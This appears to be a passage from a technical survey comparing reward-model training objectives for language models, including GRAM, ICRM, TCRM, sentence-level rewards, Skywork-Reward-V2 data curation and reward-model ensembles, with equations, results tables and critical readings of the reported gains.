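| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With likelihood loss | 72.7 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 68.3 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
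| Llama 3.2 3B | With likelihood loss | 65.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |

On all three tests, the loss improved the larger model's results and worsened the smaller model's. Wang and colleagues don't state the weight they gave it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unfamiliar data was lower with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 than with smaller non-zero values, so a badly chosen weight could explain the smaller model's worse results. Either way, a developer would have to tune $\alpha$ for each model, preferably on pairs from outside the training distribution.

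### Learning to write responses before judging them

GRAM, Wang and colleagues' method, trains on text generation in a separate stage before preference training. It is a generative reward model that takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter A or B for the better one, so it has no reward head.

In the first stage, the model learns to write both responses given only the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log\pi(y_a, y_b \mid x) = -\log\pi(y_a \mid x) - \log\pi(y_b \mid x, y_a).$$

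The first stage requires pairs of responses but no labels. The second term of its loss trains the model to predict one response after reading the other, which Wang and colleagues expect to teach it how responses to the same prompt differ. In the second stage, the model learns to predict the preferred letter with label smoothing, so raising its confidence above 90% doesn't lower the loss. They show that this is the Bradley-Terry loss with label smoothing, except that the difference between the model's raw outputs for the two letters replaces the difference between two rewards.

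Both stages used the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, but the first stage did not use the labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a generative reward model without the first stage or the smoothing and 74.1% for a standard reward model with a reward head. More than half of GRAM's 11-point lead over the standard model comes from the switch to a generative model. In a separate ablation, removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points.

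The advantage of the plain generative model fits the theory of feature distortion. The model predicts the letter with the pretrained language-model head, so no random head disturbs the layers below. Like linear probing in the image experiments, it was less accurate than the standard model on familiar data (66.8% against 69.3%) and more accurate on unfamiliar data. But the advantage could also arise because the model receives both responses at once, which makes errors easier to spot. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

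The first stage was particularly helpful when labels were scarce. Wang and colleagues adapted the model to judging summaries with 5,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage. It was 67.4% after pretraining on 100,000 unlabelled pairs with all summaries removed, and 74.7% after pretraining on unlabelled summaries alone. Training on text generation therefore helped even when the subject was different, but relevant text helped much more.

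GRAM also gave better results in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with GRAM using PPO won 12.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 5.3% for one trained with the likelihood-regularised reward model and 4.6% for the policy before PPO. GRAM needs more computation than a reward head because it scores each response by comparing it with a second one and must run twice to cancel position bias. Wang and colleagues used the policy's most likely answer as the second response.

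In *GRAM-R²*, a successor from largely the same team, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) also teach the reward model to explain its judgments. They argue that pretraining on responses teaches a model what people prefer but not why. They train one model to write a justification for a known label, and use its output to train the reward model on labelled and unlabelled pairs.

### Written critiques for a model that judges images

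*Joint Reward Modeling* keeps the reward head and, as in GRM, trains it together with the language-model head. The task is to judge whether a model has edited an image as instructed. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 training examples, and the language-model head learns to reproduce them. After training, the model scores with the reward head alone, so the critiques add no computation to scoring.

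The best weight for the language loss was 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.01 in GRM. At such weights, the text is a large part of what the model learns. Control experiments varied the text while keeping the images, preference labels and reward model the same.

| Text for the language loss | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.652 | 46.9 |
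| Neutral captions | 0.823 | 0.671 | 78.7 |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong images | 0.683 | 0.592 | – |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 0.840 | 0.682 | – |
| Critiques written to match the score | 0.851 | 0.693 | 91.8 |

Neutral captions, which describe the images and the change between them without judging the result, produced about half of the full gain on both benchmarks. As with the general text in GRM, part of the benefit didn't depend on information about quality.

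Critiques assigned to the wrong images made the reward model much worse than no text at all, although unrelated web pages helped GRM. These results are compatible because a web page is coherent by itself, and learning to predict it requires the usual skills of a language model. A critique of the wrong image teaches the model to describe things that aren't there, and so to disregard the image. The far larger weight on the language loss would make this worse.

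The effective rank in the last column measures how many directions the hidden states spread over. It nearly doubled with the critiques, so the language loss clearly changed the hidden states. It is less clear whether the loss preserved them, because the comparison doesn't include the model before training. The extra directions could be old features that ranking alone would have erased, or new ones learned from the critiques.

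The critiques seem to do more than protect the hidden states. GPT-5 scored 0.755 on EditReward-Bench when it judged the edits directly, well below the model trained on its critiques. The critiques apparently complement the preference labels by pointing to the parts of an image that matter, while the labels supply the ranking. The gains also carried over to reinforcement learning. On one image-editing benchmark, training with the full reward model raised an editor's score by 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the version with captions and 0.23 for the one without text.

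## Constraining the score at every point of the response

Training the language-model head changes the hidden states but doesn't specify what the reward head should output partway through a response. Suppose a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and a language model answers "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. If a rater prefers a correct list, the Bradley-Terry loss lowers the score at the end of the incorrect one. A useful prefix score would stay high through the 5 and drop at the 10.

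Two hybrid objectives are designed to produce such scores from ordinary preference pairs. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* introduces ICRM, which links the scores of neighbouring prefixes and links them more tightly where the next token was predictable. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) introduces temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), which trains each prefix score to predict the final score.

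### Linking neighbouring prefixes

ICRM's developers treat the score of a prefix as a probability, namely the chance that a response starting this way ends up with the top score. Let $\pi_g$ be the generator, the language model that writes the responses. A prefix can continue with any token in the vocabulary, so its score is an average over the possible next tokens:

$$r(x, y_{1:t-1}) = \pi_g(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\, r(x, y_{1:t}) + \sum_{v \neq y_t} \pi_g(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\, r(x, y_{1:t-1}, v).$$

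They call this a Bayesian decomposition, and it amounts to the law of total probability. If the generator assigns the next token probability $p$, the alternatives have total weight $1-p$, so the scores before and after the token can differ by at most $1-p$.

In the Fibonacci list, the generator might give 8 a probability of 0.98 after the 5, and 10 a probability of 0.01. Writing the 8 can then change the score by at most 0.02, while writing the 10 can change it by up to 0.99. The score therefore has to stay nearly constant over the predictable parts of a response, but can change sharply at an unlikely token. If the generator nearly always wrote 10 at this point, the score could drop only slightly when it did, which is correct because the prefix was already likely to lead to a bad response.

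The responses in a preference dataset usually come from many models, some of which are unavailable. ICRM therefore fine-tunes a language model on part of the dataset, freezes it, and uses it as the generator.

### ICRM's loss

A reward head can output any number, so ICRM first has to convert prefix scores into probabilities. It does this by comparing each prefix with the other response in the pair. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average prefix scores of the chosen and the rejected response. The confidence of a prefix in the correct label is

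$$c_t = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,1:t}) - \bar r_l\big) \quad\text{or}\quad c_t = \sigma\big(\bar r_w - r(x, y_{l,1:t})\big)$$

for the chosen and the rejected response respectively. With $p_t$ for the generator's probability of token $t$, each response adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICRM}} = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\,\big[\, c_t \log c_{t-1} + c_{t-1}\log c_t \,\big].$$

Training treats the averages and the factors multiplying the logarithms as constants, so it updates each prefix score only through that score's own logarithm, weighted by its neighbour's confidence.

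Suppose the average score for the rejected response is 0, and two neighbouring prefixes of the chosen response score 0 and 2.2, which gives them confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. If $p_t$ is 0.9, the loss pushes the lower score up with a weight of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.405$ and the higher one with a weight of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.045$. Both scores rise, but the lower one rises faster, so the gap between them narrows. If $p_t$ is 0.1, both weights are one ninth as large.

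ICRM therefore pushes the score of every prefix of a chosen response up and that of every prefix of a rejected one down. Like the prefix training of Rashid and colleagues, it gives each prefix the label of the whole response, so the correct opening "0,1,1,2,3,5" counts as rejected because of the 10 that follows.

The confidence weights limit the damage. If the model rates two neighbouring prefixes of a rejected response as good with high confidence, its confidence in the correct label may be only 0.1. With $p_t$ at 0.9, the weight is then $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.08$, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary classification loss with the same $p_t$. But the weights also reduce the correction to prefix scores that are confidently wrong.

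The obvious alternative is to penalise the difference between neighbouring scores directly. ICRM's developers argue that this makes little sense early in training, when the prefix scores are still arbitrary. When they tried it, it scored 73.3% on RewardBench, compared with 75.2% for their loss. The 75.2% apparently comes from a version of ICRM without the generator's probabilities, since the category scores are identical to that version's.

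The complete objective is $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICRM}}$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. ICRM also keeps GRM's text loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.001. For a 2-billion-parameter model, running the generator lengthens a training step from 4.6 to 5.4 seconds. Scoring a finished response takes the same amount of compute as before.

### ICRM compared with GRM

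Because ICRM builds on GRM, its developers trained GRM themselves as a baseline. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on RewardBench of reward models based on Gemma 2B, alongside the figures Yang and colleagues published for GRM.

| Training pairs | GRM, published | GRM, rerun | ICRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | – | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| 10,000 | – | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| 40,000 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
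| 400,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

With 40,000 pairs, ICRM scores 2.8 points higher than the rerun of GRM, but the rerun is 3.5 points above GRM's published result. Nearly all of that 3.5-point difference comes from the Safety category, where GRM scored 65.4% in the published result and 80.8% in the rerun. Details of the set-up can evidently matter more than the added loss. The rerun is still the fairer baseline, since it shares ICRM's code and settings. ICRM's developers also list other baselines for 400,000 pairs, but those rows repeat the results that Yang and colleagues published for Mistral with 40,000 pairs, so they don't show how those baselines perform with Gemma.

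The category that gains most also depends on the number of training pairs. With 40,000 pairs, the gain is largest on Chat Hard (48.2% against 41.0%). With 400,000, Chat Hard improves by only 1.3 points, while Safety improves by 5.6.

An ablation with 40,000 pairs tests the two weights in the loss separately. Accuracy falls from 75.8% to 75.2% without the generator's probabilities, and to 73.5% without the neighbour's confidence, which is half a point above GRM. The Bayesian argument is about the generator's probabilities, which account for at most 0.6 points of the improvement. Their effect may be small because likely tokens already appear more often in the training data, so an average over the data favours them even without explicit weights.

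### Do ICRM's prefix scores help?

A test of ICRM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model replaced the final score with a weighted average of the scores at the last tokens of the response. The weights shrink by a constant factor for each step back from the end. If the prefix scores were meaningless, this averaging should make the ranking worse.

| Reward used | GRM | ICRM |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 86.3 | 86.8 |
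| Average, factor 0.5 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Average, factor 0.7 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Average, factor 0.9 | 76.0 | 86.9 |

ICRM leads GRM by half a point with the final score and by 11 points with the slowest decay, so its scores near the end are much more consistent. But the test covers only the ends of responses, because a factor of 0.5 puts 97% of the weight on the last five tokens, and even 0.9 puts 88% on the last twenty. The best result, 89.1%, also benefits from choosing the factor on the benchmark itself.

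To test best-of-n selection in mathematics, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter reward models on solutions with known final answers, and used the model that had written those solutions as the generator. The reward models then picked among other language models' solutions to 500 problems. ICRM's picks from Llama 3 8B's solutions were correct 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 46.7% for GRM's. When the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16, GRM's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.0% and ICRM's from 51.2% to 50.0%. With Mistral's solutions, the averages were 13.3% for ICRM and 12.6% for GRM.

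On general prompts, the two reward models picked equally good responses about two thirds of the time. ICRM won 19.8% of comparisons and lost 15.0% with Llama 3 8B, and won 19.4% and lost 18.6% with Gemma 2B. With about 500 prompts, even the larger difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

The policy-training experiment used DPO rather than PPO. Gemma 2B wrote eight responses to each prompt, ICRM and GRM each picked the best and worst, and DPO trained Gemma on each set of pairs. A separate reward model gave the ICRM policy an average score of 0.678 and the GRM policy 0.676. The ICRM policy won 50.6% of direct comparisons and lost 47.3%, which is a tie given the number of prompts. It wrote shorter responses, however, so the ICRM training loss may reduce the reward model's preference for length.

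### Predicting the final score

TCRM specifies what a prefix score should be. It should equal the average final score of the responses that begin with this prefix:

$$r(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid x, y_{1:t} \,\big].$$

Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss to bring this about. The lookahead penalty compares each prefix score with the final score, and the smoothness penalty compares it with the score one token later:

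$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{look}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{1:t}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{1:t}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y_{1:t+1})]\big)^2.$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed target. Both penalties apply to the chosen and the rejected response, with a weight of 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness. TCRM doesn't need a generator, an extra head or labels for prefixes.

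Suppose the faulty Fibonacci list has a final score of −3. The lookahead penalty then pulls the score of "0,1,1,2,3,5" towards −3, although nothing is wrong with it yet. But correct lists also start with this prefix, and if their final score is 3, they pull the prefix's score towards 3. If nine out of ten lists that start this way are correct, the pulls balance at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 2.4$. After the 10, every continuation is wrong, so the target is −3 and the score drops at the mistake.

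Nikulkov's Lemma 1 is the general version of this balance. Let $Z$ be the final score, $m$ its average given the prefix, and $f$ any guess that depends only on the prefix. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-m)^2\big] + (m-f)^2,$$

so the best guess is $m$. Lemma 2 covers the smoothness penalty and works backwards from the end. The best prediction of the final score from one token earlier is its conditional average. The best prediction of *that* from two tokens earlier is an average of averages, which is again the average final score given the shorter prefix. Continuing like this gives every prefix the same value as Lemma 1. The resulting sequence of scores is a martingale, meaning that the expected change at the next token is always zero.

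The smoothness argument depends on the stop-gradient. Without it, the loss would also pull each score toward the previous one, so the score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. If the previous score was 2 and the expected next score is −2, the score would be 0 instead of −2, and the drop at a mistake would spread over several tokens.

The stop-gradient in the lookahead penalty should keep prefix scores from pulling the final score towards them. Nikulkov reports that accuracy on complete responses falls faster without it as the penalty gets stronger, but the published figures mostly show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. At a weight of 1, it is 72.8% with and 83.8% without. At 0.01, the weight used in the main experiments, the two are nearly equal (92.7% with and 92.6% without).

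The lemmas assume unlimited data and a network that can fit any function. In a real dataset, a long prefix usually occurs only once, so the model can learn an average only by generalising from similar prefixes. The target is also the model's own final score, so if the model overrates long answers, TCRM will train it to predict a high reward as soon as an answer looks likely to be long.

Nikulkov tested how well trained models match the theory. Prediction errors shrink as the prefix gets longer, but the final score minus the prefix score is positively correlated with the prefix score. The prefix scores are therefore too moderate, and a response that scores well halfway through tends to finish with an even higher score. Some error remains just before the end token, which often makes the score jump because it rules out further corrections or mistakes.

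### Accuracy on half a response

The main experiments used 90% of the pairs in Skywork 80K for training and the rest for testing. Besides a standard reward model, Nikulkov trained two alternatives that can score prefixes. ImplicitPRM uses a DPO-style loss and adds up the log-ratios of the tokens so far. This gives an implicit process reward, which is a score for each step derived from a policy's probabilities. TC-λ, originally a text classification method, adds a single penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, and the penalty's target for each prefix is an exponentially weighted mixture of later scores.

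The table shows each model's pairwise accuracy, in percent, given only the first half of each response and given the full responses.

| Base model | Half: standard | Half: ImplicitPRM | Half: TC-λ | Half: TCRM | Full: standard | Full: ImplicitPRM | Full: TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
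| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 | 93.5 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 92.5 |

Standard reward models are 48% to 60% accurate when comparing half-finished responses, so their scores are close to useless at that point. This is much better evidence than the 40 pairs from Rashid and colleagues. TCRM raises accuracy on half-finished responses to 88.9% for the largest model and changes accuracy on complete responses by at most 0.6 points.

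ImplicitPRM does best on half responses for three of the four smallest Qwen models, perhaps because its score is a running sum in which every token counts from the start. However, it loses 6 to 11 points of accuracy on complete responses. TC-λ's accuracy on complete responses is within about a point of the standard model's, but on half responses it is 2 to 14 points below TCRM's in all six comparisons.

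The 88.9% accuracy on half responses also depends on the dataset. When trained and tested on Anthropic HH, where labels are noisier, TCRM reached 66.1% on half responses and 72.5% on complete ones. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 76.1% and 81.9%. A model trained on Skywork 80K reached only 58.0% on half responses from HH, though its accuracy on complete ones was not much higher (62.6%).

On the actual Fibonacci response, the standard model's prefix scores jump around without a pattern. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. When Nikulkov added an eleventh number to a correct list, TCRM lowered the score for going past the requested ten. These are single examples, but they illustrate how a developer could use prefix scores, for example to find the token that made a reward model reject a response.

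Better prefix scores made less difference on RewardBench 2, which tests complete responses. TCRM raised the standard model's score from 47.4% to 53.2% for Qwen3 8B, from 73.4% to 74.4% for Qwen3 32B and from 67.3% to 68.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the two smallest models, TCRM beat the standard model by 7 to 9 points, but TC-λ and ImplicitPRM did even better. Nikulkov describes the gains at larger scale as consistent, but TCRM lowered the score for Qwen3 14B from 72.2% to 71.1%.

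### The cost of a strong penalty

Nikulkov varied the penalties one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Penalty | Weight | Half responses | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.4 | 92.6 |
| Lookahead | 0.01 | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| Lookahead | 0.1 | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| Lookahead | 1 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| Smoothness | 0.1 | 61.1 | 92.4 |
| Smoothness | 3 | 82.1 | 91.5 |
| Smoothness | 10 | 76.7 | 87.3 |

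Setting the lookahead weight to 1 lowers accuracy on complete responses by nearly 20 points. Accuracy on half responses also falls, because a prefix score can't be more accurate than the final score it predicts. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent these drops because the same weights compute all the scores, and the easiest way to make every prefix score agree with the final score is to make all scores similar.

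The two penalties work better together. At the default weights, lookahead alone gave 77.9% on half responses and smoothness alone gave 61.1%, while the main experiment with both gave 84.7%. The lookahead penalty provides a target that doesn't depend on other prefix scores, and the smoothness penalty reduces noise between tokens.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Reward models usually learn this task from labels for each step, which are expensive. Nikulkov trained TCRM on the same data as ImplicitPRM, where the label depends only on the final answer. A step counts as wrong if TCRM's score falls between the start and end of the step by more than a threshold, which was set on one of the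 benchmark's four parts.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Each step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Each step | 73.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answer | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answer | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow PRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Each step | 28.4 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | General preferences | 23.7 |

TCRM scores 33 points below the best model trained on step labels. Little of this gap is due to size, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the best one scores 73.5. Step labels don't guarantee a good result, though, as the RLHFlow model shows. Among models that learn only from outcomes, TCRM leads ImplicitPRM by 1.7 points, mainly because it scores higher on olympiad problems (34.8 against 28.0). It scores lower than ImplicitPRM on grade-school problems.

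When Nikulkov trained TCRM on Skywork 80K, the F1 score was only 23.7, even though Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data reaches 84.7% accuracy on half responses. Predicting which of two half-finished responses will be preferred is evidently much easier than finding the step that makes a solution wrong. A confident tone or a familiar format might be enough to predict the preference.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar result with log-ratios in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model beat DPO by 11 points on ProcessBench. Its advantage was much smaller in best-of-n, where it averaged 28.1, compared with 25.1 for ImplicitPRM. DPO and ImplicitPRM were competitive at picking complete solutions but did badly at locating errors, so a reward model can rank finished responses well without being able to find the mistakes in them.

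They then used the change in predicted success at each token for reinforcement learning, scoring both the token the policy sampled and other likely tokens at the same position. This consistently improved reasoning when the scores came from their prefix values, but brought only limited gains with ordinary implicit rewards. Prefix scores need to be especially reliable for tokens the policy did not sample, because no final answer is available to correct a mistaken score.

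### A reward model that is also a value model

TCRM's prefix scores estimate the same quantity as PPO's value model. Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to train such a model. Monte Carlo learning compares each estimate with the reward eventually received, while temporal-difference learning compares it with the estimate one step later. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, these comparisons are TCRM's lookahead and smoothness penalties, respectively, with the reward model's own final score in place of the observed reward.

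Nikulkov therefore used TCRM as both reward model and value model to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO. In one version the value model is the frozen TCRM, and in another a small set of LoRA weights adapts it to the policy during training. The KL penalty has to stay outside the reward for this to work, because TCRM predicts only the reward model's score.

| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
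|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with LoRA | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| TCRM, frozen | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

Both versions use 27% less memory, but only the frozen one is faster. Gemini 3 Pro compared the policy from the LoRA version with one from standard PPO on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The TCRM policy won 33.7% of the comparisons and the standard one won 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order. The frozen version's quality was measured only with a separate reward model, which gave it scores comparable to standard PPO's.

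The result supports using TCRM to save memory, but not the idea that better prefix scores lead to better policies, at least for responses of up to 1,024 tokens. A standard value model caught up after 20 to 30 training steps, so TCRM's accurate start gave it only a brief advantage. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps while a standard value model learned made the final policy worse, because those steps used up prompts without improving the policy. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from training the value model first, but on long mathematical solutions.

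*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (ICLR 2026) proposes training a value model directly on the preference data, without a reward model. It argues that reinforcement learning adds no new preference labels, so a value model that learns from the reward model's scores can't contain more information than the original pairs. TCRM instead keeps the final score as a reward and gets the values from the same network.

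### Scoring sentences

A token often means little by itself, so a sentence may be a better unit to score. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, split each response into sentences $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ with a separate segmentation model. The reward of a sentence is the score after it minus the score before it, and the reward of the response is a weighted sum:

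$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\, s(x, c_1, \ldots, c_i) - s(x, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}) \,\big].$$

Here $s$ is the output of the reward head, and an attention layer computes the weights $w_i$, which add up to one. The Bradley-Terry loss trains all the components on the usual preference labels. If all the weights were 1, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving only the final score minus a constant for the prompt. The loss constrains the scores at sentence boundaries only because the weights differ.

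Qiu and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The sentence-level model scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary reward model and 76.4% for one that sums token scores. They also trained policies with the reward models and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the responses. Policies trained with sentence rewards beat those trained with an ordinary reward model in 58.5% of comparisons, but only 51.4% after a correction for length, so much of the advantage may come from longer responses.

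They also trained a policy using the differences between an ordinary reward model's scores at sentence boundaries as rewards. The policy trained with the sentence-level model beat this one 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after the length correction. Ordinary prefix scores therefore harm training when used as rewards for parts of a response, which matches their near-chance accuracy in Nikulkov's tests.

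### Dividing a score after training

Reward redistribution, used by Chan and colleagues, by SCAR, and by Chen and colleagues, divides the reward model's final score across the response during reinforcement learning. This can make a policy easier to train, but it leaves the reward model and its ranking of complete responses unchanged.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with Chan and colleagues' attention-based method and SCAR by training Gemma 2 9B on Anthropic HH, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their policy won 51.5% of comparisons with the attention-based policy and lost 38.0%. Against the SCAR policy, it won about 48% and lost about 43%. In stress tests with higher learning rates, training was more likely to become unstable early on when the reward was divided only among tokens, and stayed comparatively stable when it was divided among sentences. This favours coarser units when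 the final score is noisy, though the comparison doesn't include a reward model with trained prefix scores.

Nikulkov's ProcessBench experiment compares the two approaches on the same network, a TCRM model trained on mathematics. Splitting the model's final score according to attention gave an F1 score of 24.7, while using its prefix scores gave 44.9. Attention may have done worse because a network can attend as strongly to a correct step as to a wrong one.

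## Other remedies for the same faults

A hybrid objective is meant to help the reward model learn more from the same preference pairs. Developers can also improve the pairs, combine several reward models, have the reward model reason before it judges, or keep training it as the policy changes. Several of these remedies keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so their results help show which faults come from the loss and which from the data.

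### More and cleaner pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset behind the low style bias of the company Skywork's reward models on RM-Bench. Skywork gathered about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model writes notes on each pair, including how controversial it is and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators must look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, then choose the better response themselves. Skywork trains a reward model on other pairs, which language models have labelled, and tests it on the human-checked ones. For every checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, Skywork retrieves eight similar unchecked pairs. If the model gave the correct label a probability $p$ above 0.5, Skywork retrieves $\lceil 8(1-p)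 \rceil$, which is only one pair when the model is confident ($p = 0.9$). Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage is automated. Skywork trains another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. It keeps a new pair if the pair's label agrees with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs passed.

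Skywork then trained eight reward models on these pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, with older models. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
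| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with rejected pairs added back | 97.8 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

For the last row, Skywork swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that had failed the filters. This helped, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

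With the same loss and model size, better data raised the average by almost 17 points. None of the hybrid objectives has produced a gain of that size on a comparable set of tests. GRM, the hybrid in the table, is level with the older Skywork model, and Liu and colleagues count it among the models built on similar data. Their Gemma 2 2B model, trained on the new pairs, averaged 74.0, compared with 65.8 for the GRM model of the same size. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss, because Skywork did not train a hybrid on the 26 million curated pairs.

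In an earlier version of the dataset, training on 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model, while training on about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. The benefit also depended on how people checked the pairs. The average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they were also given the notes, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples gained only 0.1 points.

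The annotation was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 people labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs and less than $100,000, not counting the cost of the language models or the 64 GPUs used for training.

Skywork's annotators favoured clear-cut pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Benchmarks also consist of clear-cut pairs, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary requests where people disagree. But the gains did carry over to reinforcement learning. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the older Skywork model lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new one raised it to 40.9.

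A reward model trained on general data can still be unfit for a particular task. When Zhu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 to train a code-writing model, the policy solved an average of 29.3% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when the reward came from running tests. They then trained the same reward model further on their own pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and the policy trained with it reached 38.6%. Some of this improvement may come from their syntax check and reward transformation, but the result shows that a plain Bradley-Terry model can provide a useful reward even for programs that differ by one bug.

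Deliberate attacks remain a problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, including ones from the Skywork and GRM families, on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit the reward model. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but every model did poorly on at least one type of attack. Removing words that express uncertainty was especially effective. A GRM model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good response in only 21.4% of those pairs, so keeping the language-model head did not protect it against this attack.

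### Several reward models instead of one

Two reward models can be equally accurate on held-out pairs and still disagree about unfamiliar responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. Accuracy on held-out summaries had a standard deviation of less than one point among the 25 reward models of each size. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries first among the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

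An ensemble uses this disagreement. It scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models all give response A a score of 2, but give response B scores of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. B has the higher average, 2.6, but its variance is 3.84. Subtracting half the variance lowers B's score to 0.68 and leaves A's at 2, so A wins. A also wins if the ensemble takes the lowest score.

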